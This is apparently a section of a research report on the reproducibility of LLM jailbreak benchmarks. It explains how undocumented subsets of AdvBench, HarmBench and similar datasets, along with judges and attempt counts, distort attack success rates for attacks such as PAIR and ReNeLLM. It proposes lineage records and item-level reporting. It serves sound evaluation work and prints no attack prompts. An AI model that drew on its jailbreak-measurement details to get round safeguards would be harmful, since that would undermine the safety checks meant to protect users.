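The number of items does not always identify which items a paper used. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists 300 HarmBench samples, which fits at least two selections. It also lists 450 XSTest samples for measuring over-refusal on benign queries, but 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe. If every refusal counted as an over-refusal, a model that correctly refused all 200 unsafe prompts and no others would have an over-refusal rate of 44%.

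Documenting benchmark variants well takes little space. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) uses a single table to compare four original benchmarks with the versions it ran. The table shows that the paper used 200 of HarmBench's 510 behaviors, and 6,541 sentences from a cleaned-up revision of ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset that originally had about 274,000.

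Larger reviews have counted other things. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on binary outcomes such as pass or fail. That finding describes the benchmarks' design, not which versions later papers ran. *Frontier Lag* (2026) is a better guide for counting versions because it audits individual papers, but its proposed reporting standard concerns versions of AI models rather than benchmarks.

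A similar audit of datasets could start from the more than 5,700 papers that Golchin and Wetter counted. Many of those papers probably cite a benchmark without running it, so the auditors would have to discard the ones with no test. They should also search full texts for the benchmarks' names, to catch papers that cite only Chen by mistake. Two people would then independently read a random sample and sort each paper into one of four groups:

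- it used the whole benchmark
- it used a subset that a reader could rebuild
- it used a subset that a reader could not rebuild
- it does not give enough information to tell

With 400 papers, the 95% interval for any group's share would extend at most about five percentage points each way. Auditors who only read the papers would still miss errors like the wrongly loaded table. To find those, they would have to run the code and report a separate rate for papers with published code.

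### Two conditions for comparing scores

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition for comparing ASRs is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Each probability depends on what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the requests represent, and the attack conditions, such as the number of attempts. The second condition, measurement validity, requires a list of requests that represents the population and a judge that applies the success criterion correctly.

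The first condition fails when one score allows many attempts and the other allows one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. They counted a request as a success if any of its answers passed, and got an ASR of 83% without a jailbreak. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for plain requests with one attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

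The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The expected ASRs are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more of the first model's successes and counts more of the second model's failures as successes.

If the judge made each kind of mistake equally often for both models, and was more likely to flag a successful attack than a failed one, the ASRs would rank the models correctly but would still be wrong about how high each rate is.

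Neither condition requires identical lists. A medical trial compares groups of different patients, and two lists of requests can also differ if both are fair samples of the same population. But many subsets in use are not random samples, so readers have little reason to assume they are fair.

### PAIR at 62% and ReNeLLM at 58.9%

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) lists the reported ASRs of 30 attacks and reruns each attack, aiming to match its paper's settings. The reported ASR is 62.0% for PAIR and 58.9% for ReNeLLM. Both rows list AdvBench as the dataset and GPT-4 as the target and judge, so PAIR appears slightly stronger.

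PAIR's 62% and ReNeLLM's 58.9% probably come from different lists. The 62% matches Chao and colleagues' result on their 50 hand-picked requests. Huang and colleagues list ReNeLLM's dataset as AdvBench without marking a subset, which suggests the full list of 520. The 58.9% can't be from a single run on 50 requests, because 29 successes would be 58% and 30 would be 60%. It doesn't fit a single run on 520 either, since 306 successes would be 58.8% and 307 would be 59.0%, so it may be an average.

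The two lists also give different weights to harmful goals, and neither is a random sample of some wider population.

Both attacks can try several prompts per request, but the table does not give the number. The name "GPT-4" doesn't identify which release was the target, what instructions the judge had or what judge score counted as a success.

Even if everything else matched, PAIR's 3.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. With scores from 50 and 520 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

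The order of the two attacks may well be wrong. In reruns by Fang and colleagues, PAIR scored 64.0% and ReNeLLM 72.4%. *FlipAttack*, by Liu and colleagues, provides better evidence because it compares both attacks on the same requests with the same judge. Averaged over five models, ReNeLLM led by 27 points on all 520 requests and by 19 on the subset of 50. Both attacks were rivals to the paper's own, so any tendency of researchers to tune their own attack more carefully would not favor either one.

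Other rows suggest that "AdvBench" refers to more than one list in this table. Fang and colleagues give FlipAttack's reported ASR on GPT-4o as 100%, but neither version of the *FlipAttack* paper reports that result on all 520 requests. The 100% figure probably comes from the test on 50 requests.

The reruns have a similar problem, because some may have used a shorter list of requests than the original test. Of the 23 rerun scores on AdvBench, 16 are even whole percentages, as every score on 50 requests must be. For six of those 16 attacks, the originally reported score doesn't fit a single run on 50 requests. A shorter list would add sampling error to a comparison meant to show how well the attacks reproduce.

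### Are dataset versions a minor problem?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that judges, attempts and settings matter more than the version of the dataset. Scores do vary widely when the requests stay the same:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template, numerical precision or filtering of the attack text | Attack, model and use of a system prompt | 71% to 85% | Beyer and colleagues |
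| System prompt removed | Attack, model and other settings | 77% to 47% | Beyer and colleagues |
| Judge, from refusal phrases to a language model | 50 translated requests on three models | 96.0% to 2.7% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Attempts, from 1 to 100 | 50 unaltered requests, model and judge | 0% to 50% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Random seed used in further training | 440 SORRY-Bench instructions, starting model and training data | 73% to 82% | Fraser and colleagues |

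The last row is from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same small model five times, changing only the seed. The row gives the lowest and highest shares of harmful requests that the resulting models fulfilled.

The 96.0% figure in the table is mostly an artifact. Nguyen and colleagues translated each request into four languages, and the phrase check counted a success if any of the four replies lacked a listed refusal phrase. They read one selected reply from Vicuna for each of the 50 requests, and 31 of those replies only translated the request back into English. The true rate must be far below 96%, but it is uncertain because they did not independently validate the model judge that gave 2.7%.

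More careful judges also give different results. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) rechecked small samples of responses labeled as successful jailbreaks in three datasets. Between 22.1% and 51.0% failed a stricter test for accuracy and relevance.

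The best direct comparison of request lists and scoring methods is in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which took both from five benchmarks and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Changing the scoring method gave a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in a model's unsafe rate, while changing the requests gave 9.9. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive, since scoring mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models. Two versions of the same benchmark would usually have more in common than these five request lists, which strengthens the case that versions matter less than scoring methods.

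So the objection is probably right about ordinary subsets. Beyer and colleagues concede that 50 requests can be enough to show that a new attack works if its effect is large. But the objection is wrong about changes to the text, since rewording raised the ASR by more than 80 points in Golchin and Wetter's test.

Lighter rewording also affects scores. Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o move HarmBench requests into settings such as finance and sports while keeping their harmful intent. The setting had a medium to large effect on the scores of all five models they tested. Some requests may have become milder when rewritten, although a second model rated the rewrites highly overall.

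A stronger reply is that nobody can measure the other causes of a score difference without knowing which list of requests each paper used. The difference between two papers' scores combines the effects of the requests, the judge, the number of attempts, the settings and chance. Separating these effects requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed.

In an example from Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the average unsafe rate was 97.4% on ForbiddenQuestions and 20.1% on JailbreakBench when each benchmark's own scoring was used. When they scored the ForbiddenQuestions responses with JailbreakBench's method, the rate fell to about 12%. With the same scoring, the ForbiddenQuestions requests led to less unsafe behavior than JailbreakBench's, so the scoring method accounts for the whole 77-point gap. They could work this out only because they had both lists of requests.

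The list of requests can also change how much the choice of judge affects scores. In the same study, scoring methods agreed fairly well on responses to StrongREJECT's requests (a standard deviation of 10.7 points) but less well on responses to requests from the HarmEval benchmark (19.7 points). A correction for the judge that works on one list may therefore fail on another.

Identifying the requests does not fix a bad judge, and someone with time for only one check on a surprisingly high ASR should probably look at the judge and the number of attempts first. But those checks will not explain why two papers disagree if one of them used a list of requests that nobody else can find.

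### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons within one paper are the most reliable, provided that the researchers ran every attack on the same requests with the same judge and a similar number of attempts. An undocumented selection of requests distorts these comparisons less because it applies to every attack. The selection can still favor one attack, and readers can't tell whether the ranking would hold on other requests.

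Scores in the same table are not necessarily comparable. Researchers may have copied some of them from an earlier paper, as probably happened in *Sugar-Coated Poison*, or trained their own attack on some of the test requests, as Feng and colleagues did.

Rankings of models are fairly reliable at the extremes and unreliable in the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out one scoring method that rated nearly every response unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest of the 13 models in every remaining combination, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. A large gap between two papers may be real, but readers first need to rule out a difference in judges or number of attempts, since either can produce a gap of 50 points or more.

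Fang and colleagues tried to match each paper's settings, but their reruns still differed from the reported scores by 5.7 points on average, so a lead of five or six points between papers is weak evidence of a better attack. The same problem affects every row of a leaderboard that matches results by dataset name. Trends over time are also doubtful when the prompt list changed along with the models, as it did for MultiJail in Kiswahili.

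Some claims don't depend on a comparison between papers. One harmful answer, checked by a person, proves that a model can produce it, whichever list the request came from. But a low ASR on an unidentified list doesn't prove that the model resists harmful requests in general, because the list may omit the ones that would have succeeded.

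## Records that would make results comparable

Researchers usually know which requests they used, because they downloaded a particular file and kept particular rows. Readers lack that information only because researchers don't write it down. The table lists nine practices that would preserve it, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Practice | Who does it | A problem it would have prevented or made easy to trace |
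|---|---|---|
| Cite the dataset in full, with its version and split | Authors | Scores on 159 HarmBench behaviors quoted simply as "HarmBench" |
| Give the file's revision and checksum | Authors | AdvBench (Zou) described as 500 requests in some papers and 520 in others |
| Give every item a permanent identifier | Maintainers | JailbreakBench items that readers can trace to AdvBench only by searching for the text |
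| List the items used | Authors | The unidentified 50 requests in *Sugar-Coated Poison* |
| Record each item's source and edits | Maintainers | SORRY-Bench instructions whose origins got lost in rewriting |
| Rename every edited version | Whoever edits it | A second Kiswahili MultiJail under the old name |
| Publish results for each item | Authors | The 23-point drop on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that outsiders cannot explain |
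| Provide an official small subset | Maintainers | At least four ways of picking 50 AdvBench requests |
| Announce withdrawn items | Maintainers | HEx-PHI scores on 330 instructions set beside scores on 300 |

Xin and colleagues gave a full citation, but it led to the wrong AdvBench. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would still have let readers confirm that they had found the right file. Two files with the same SHA-256 checksum, a common kind with 64 characters, are for all practical purposes identical. Files with different checksums may still contain the same requests, because changing a line break changes the checksum. Authors should also give the revision, which is the hosting site's label for one saved state of the dataset, because a checksum doesn't help readers find the file.

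Row numbers work as identifiers only while the file stays the same. If a maintainer deletes row 40, row 41 becomes row 40, and existing references to later rows are off by one. Permanent identifiers avoid this, provided that maintainers never reuse the identifier of a withdrawn item.

Renaming a variant is easy, but it means giving up a well-known name that impresses reviewers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues still named theirs SneakyAdvBench, so nobody is likely to mistake a score on it for one on AdvBench.

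An official small subset, which Beyer and colleagues also recommend, takes work to design. A score on 50 requests is imprecise, so maintainers could publish several non-overlapping sets of 50, and researchers with more money could run two or three.

Announcing withdrawals is last on the list because it requires someone to still be maintaining the benchmark years later. Beyer and colleagues observe that academia gives too little credit for maintaining evaluation software, and the same is probably true of maintaining datasets.

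### A complete record for 50 AdvBench requests

The record below describes a fictional selection from AdvBench (Zou). The revision, dates and checksums are made up, and the checksums are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | AdvBench-Zou-Tenth-50, version 1.0.0 |
| Contents | 50 harmful behaviors in English; no harmful strings |
| Parent dataset | AdvBench, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023); unrelated to Advbench, from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) |
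| Parent file | The 520 behaviors that Zou's group published under "llm-attacks" |
| Parent revision | 4e1b07a, downloaded December 1, 2026 |
| Parent checksum (SHA-256) | 9c41…e07b |
| Row numbering | From 0, leaving out the header |
| Selection rule | Every tenth row from 0 to 490 |
| Item identifiers | Z-000, Z-010, Z-020 and so on, up to Z-490 |
| Items dropped after selection | None |
| Near-duplicates | Not checked |
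| Edits | None; every item matches the parent file exactly |
| Earlier origin of the items | Unknown; Zou's group wrote some behaviors by hand and generated others with a model |
| Items used for development | Z-005, Z-015, Z-025, Z-035 and Z-045, all outside the selection |
| Overlap with other benchmarks | JBB-Behaviors took 18 items from AdvBench; number in this selection not checked |
| Withdrawn items | None as of December 1, 2026 |
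| Checksum of the selected items | 2ad8…51fc |
| Contact | The maintainer's name and e-mail address |

Anyone with the parent file could rebuild the list in a minute, and the record contains no harmful text, so authors could print it in an appendix. The selection rule needs no random seed, so the result doesn't depend on the software. The rule also spreads the selection over nearly the whole file, which avoids picking related entries that sit next to each other.

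"Unknown" and "not checked" are useful entries. A blank beside "near-duplicates" could mean that there were none or that nobody looked.

If somebody later corrects a spelling mistake in Z-130, the selection needs a new version number and a note on that item. If somebody translates all 50 requests into Zulu, the translation needs a new name and its own record, with this selection listed as the parent. Readers could follow such records back to Zou's file however many people had edited the list.

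The record identifies only the requests. The model, the judge and the number of attempts belong with the results.

### Comparing two papers on the items they share

Suppose a paper tests an attack on this selection and reports 35 successes out of 50, or 70%. Another paper tests a rival attack on the first 300 rows of the same file, against the same model, and reports 180 successes, or 60%. Going by the totals, the rival attack is 10 percentage points worse.

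The two lists have 30 items in common, which are the multiples of ten below 300. If both papers publish a verdict for every item, a reader can line them up:

| | Rival succeeded | Rival failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack succeeded | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| First attack failed | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The rival attack succeeded on 70% of the shared items, compared with 60% for the first attack. The first attack's total was higher because it also succeeded on 17 of the 20 items that the rival was not tested on.

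To judge how solid the rival's lead is, let b be the number of shared items on which only the rival succeeded, c the number on which only the first attack did, and n the number of shared items. Then

difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 6, c = 3 and n = 30, the difference is 10 points and the standard error is 9.8 points. These figures are enough for a reader to see that the results don't establish which attack is better.

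The comparison also requires the same judge and the same number of attempts. If both papers published the model's responses, a reader could run a single judge over all 60 of them. JailbreakBench's stored results contain roughly what a reader needs to match the number of attempts. For each behavior, Chao and colleagues record how many queries an attack made and which query first succeeded. In the example they print, PAIR succeeded on query 5 of 30, so that success would still count in a comparison with an attack limited to ten queries.

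Item-level results help only when studies share enough items. Two random selections of 50 AdvBench requests have few in common, so item-level results would help little with most past comparisons between small subsets. They become much more useful once researchers settle on an official subset.

### What exists in 2026

JailbreakBench is the best-documented of the older harm benchmarks. Besides the source field, each row has an index that also appears in the stored results, so readers can match attacks behavior by behavior.

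JailbreakBench's source field labels 55 behaviors "Original", meaning original to JailbreakBench, which can mislead readers once someone copies the list. *JBB Behaviors*, a copy under another account on the dataset hub Hugging Face, keeps that label. Someone who builds a new benchmark from the copy could easily credit those behaviors to the wrong people. Maintainers should therefore write their own dataset's name in the source field instead of "Original".

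Stanford's AIMS group collects item-level results in its *Measurement Data Bank*, which has 270 benchmarks, 8.4 million items and 92.1 million responses as of October 2026. AIMS classes about 444,000 of the items (roughly 5%) as safety. The JailbreakBench entry lists each judge's decisions separately, so a reader can check whether a score changed because the judge changed.

The catalog has naming problems of its own. It lists HarmBench twice, once with 62,160 items and once with 403, which isn't the size of any official part of HarmBench. It also lists XSTest twice, with 2,250 items and with 450. The larger XSTest entry covers five models and has exactly five times as many items, so it probably counts each prompt once per model.

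The two HarmBench entries may use opposite scales. In the smaller one, 1 is the best score and means a safe answer. The larger one contains judgments of attack success, where 1 would normally mean that the attack succeeded. If so, pooling the scores without reading the descriptions would give meaningless results.

"Item" is also ambiguous. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, but its entry has 2,001 items, so most items must be attack prompts or something similar. Two attacks on the same behavior then look like different items. *OpenEval*, an archive of 10.7 million responses described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), handles this better because it stores the original item separately from the text that the model received. An attacked or translated prompt therefore stays linked to the request it came from.

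*Every Eval Ever* (2026) takes a similar approach, with one record for the whole test and a linked record for each item. Its format doesn't allow extra top-level fields, which keeps the records uniform, but anyone who wants to add a lineage field has to fit it inside an existing field or wait for a new version.

#### Dataset descriptions and version numbers

Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that publishes it, counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions and lists Hugging Face and Kaggle among the sites that embed them. Version 1.1 added a way to record what a dataset, a file or a single value was derived from. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) also has fields for versions, splits and checksums, so the format could hold most of the record for the 50 requests.

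However, a description can be valid without most of this. The specification only recommends giving a version, and checksums are optional. The figure of 700,000 is therefore weak evidence of how many datasets have a usable lineage. Hubs can generate descriptions from existing documentation, but they can't add a history that nobody recorded. Errors are also easy to miss. In the specification's opening example, both "sha256" checksums have 32 characters instead of 64, so they are probably a different kind of checksum.

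Croissant's versioning advice for continuously updated datasets is a poor fit for benchmarks. For datasets such as daily stock prices, MLCommons recommends keeping the same version number when new data arrives. If a harm benchmark's maintainers followed that advice and added 50 requests, scores would change under the same version number.

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has the stricter rule that benchmarks need. According to its *Task Versioning* page, each test's version has a number and a letter, such as 2-A for MASK, a test of honesty in language models. Any change to the dataset, prompts or scoring that could affect results raises the number, so 3-D becomes 4-D. A change of letter means only that people have to run the test differently. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, contributors describe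 each change in one line that includes the test's name. The same format would suit notices of withdrawn items.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* slightly overstates how comparable results with the same version number are, because users can still choose their own settings. The example in Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* runs a single split of a test, and somebody else could run a different split of the same version.

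Nobody seems to have counted how many safety benchmarks or jailbreak papers use these tools. Far fewer probably use them than could, since some papers from 2026 still don't identify which part of a benchmark they used.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons also runs a jailbreak benchmark with unusually thorough records, although many of them are private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight downloadable models on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. The models received every request unchanged and then under known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 points that the team calls the resilience gap.

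In version 0.5, from October 2025, the gap was 19.8 points, so models might seem to have become much more robust within a year. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the numbers that way, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. For the three smaller models in version 1.0, the gap was about 21 points, close to the old figure. (Version 0.7 was a classification of attacks with no test results, and version 1.1 is in preparation.)

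For the many attacks with adjustable settings, the team chose the most successful settings using about 15 requests that are not among the 264 test requests. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was used to help write the prompts for one attack, and a compressed version of the same model, with "Turbo" added to its name, was among the eight tested. The team noticed this overlap only after running the test, and estimates that removing the attack would not change the tested model's grade.

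For version 1.1, the team plans to match models by the underlying trained model instead of by name. Catching this overlap would have required a record of what the Turbo version was made from, because compression changes the file and therefore its checksum.

When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, the team replaced it with a valid one from a different attack in the same category. This is reasonable for testing models, since a garbled prompt is not a useful test. But a real attacker would be left with the failed prompts, so the results may overstate the success of attacks that often produce them. Replacements also change the mix of attacks, and outsiders cannot see which prompts the team replaced.

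#### Success rates that the team could not reproduce

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. They give several likely reasons, including different definitions of success. Some attacks are also years old and worked better on the models of the time, and attacks tuned to one model don't always work on others.

The list of requests probably differed too, though the team doesn't mention it as a cause. Its 15 or so development requests came from AILuminate, MLCommons' own safety benchmark, whereas the original papers mostly used lists such as AdvBench and HarmBench. The team also withholds the names of the attacks, so readers can't tell which published results failed to reproduce.

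The judge's published error rates are inconsistent with the benchmark's scores. The judge marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of all responses in the benchmark as unsafe, even if every one had been safe. Under attack, it marked only 18.65%. The responses that the team used to measure the errors must therefore differ a lot from those in the full test, so nobody can use the published rates to correct the scores. Other researchers could explain the mismatch if they had the response and verdict for each item.

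### Open lists and hidden lists

The strongest reason to keep requests secret is that public ones get into training data. A developer could train a model to refuse all 520 AdvBench requests and get a very low ASR without making the model much safer. Chao and colleagues suggest that developers train on JailbreakBench's stored attack prompts, which may well make models safer but spoils those prompts as a test.

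Lineage records don't solve this problem, but they don't make it worse. The record for the 50 requests has row numbers and checksums, which a model can't use to learn to refuse those requests. The records also don't have to spread harmful content. Researchers can publish identifiers and verdicts openly and give only approved people access to the attack prompts and responses. The public then can't rescore the responses with another judge, which is a real loss, but anyone can still compare two papers on their shared items.

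Outsiders also can't check whether the requests on a hidden list are any good. Chouldechova and colleagues could find fault with the political requests in an earlier evaluation only because they could read them.

MLCommons's AILuminate has a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts and a private official set. Approved auditors can see the full records of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. So far, one organization has reviewed the attack code, but it is an MLCommons member and therefore not fully independent. The 264 requests in version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark came from the public set, so developers could have trained on them. MLCommons plans to switch to the private set for version 1.1, which will make scores harder to compare with those from version 1.0.

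A maintainer can make a hidden list a little more trustworthy by publishing a checksum for each request on the day of release. If the maintainer later reveals the requests, anyone can recompute the checksums and confirm that nobody swapped or edited an item.

However, harmful requests are short and many are already public, so somebody could compute the checksums of all 520 AdvBench requests and look for matches on the hidden list. The maintainer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each request before computing its checksum, and revealing the string later. But then two groups with hidden lists can't find shared items by comparing checksums unless they agree on the same string. Either way, checksums don't detect reworded requests, and they can't show that a request is worth asking.

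### Benchmarks that change on purpose

Another way to deal with contamination is to keep replacing the prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts from HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, uses existing attacks and four small models to generate a large pool of attack prompts, and selects prompts that work well on those four models. Every model under test gets the same prompts, so comparisons within one version are fair. When the prompts go stale, the researchers can rerun the process with newer models and attacks.

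Scores from different versions of Jailbreak Distillation are not comparable, and even the rule for selecting prompts makes a large difference. On ten models, the average attack success rate was 53.1% when Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues selected prompts from the pool at random. It was 73.3% with a rule that balances the 200 behaviors, and 81.8% with a rule that takes the prompts that succeed most. The version with the highest rate covers only 77.5% of the behaviors. A paper that reports a score on the benchmark therefore has to give the version and the selection rule.

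Some comparisons across versions are still possible if maintainers keep a set of anchor items, which stay the same from one version to the next. Suppose each version has 200 items, including the same 50 anchors:

| | Old model, version 1 | New model, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Other items | 75 of 150 (50%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| All items | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) |

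The new model's ASR is 10 points lower on the anchors but 5 points higher overall, which makes the model look less safe. The overall ASR most likely rose because the new prompts are more effective than the ones they replaced.

Fifty anchors are too few to compare two models confidently. If nine anchors succeeded only against the old model and four only against the new one, the success rates would differ by 10 points, but the formula for shared items gives a standard error of 7 points. Anchors also stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak into training data, and a leak would make new models look safer than they are. Maintainers could keep the anchors secret and replace a few in each version.

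Running an old model on the whole new version is better still, because it compares both models on all 200 items. This is usually possible with downloadable models, but companies eventually retire the models they host, and then the anchors may be the only items left to compare.

### Who would have to act

Authors can do most of this on their own, but they have little incentive to, since other researchers get most of the benefit.

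Reviewers are in the best position to change that, because authors need their approval. A reviewer only has to ask whether another group could rebuild the list of requests from the paper and its files. If not, the authors can usually supply what is missing in an afternoon. A conference could add this question to its review form without first agreeing on a metadata standard.

Dataset hubs could catch many copies automatically. When somebody uploads a file, the hub can compute its checksum and show whether an identical file is already there under another name. For altered copies, the hub could compare the rows and ask the uploader to name the parent dataset, which Croissant 1.1 already has a place to record. Hubs could also warn users when a dataset has several tables. *DiffuGuard* loaded the table meant for testing judges, and such a warning might have prevented that.

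Leaderboards should require the number of items, the split and the file's revision, and rank only results that match on all three. JailbreakBench's leaderboard goes further and links each entry to the stored prompts and responses. Sites that collect scores from published papers often won't find these details for older work, but they could still show those scores in a separate, unranked table.
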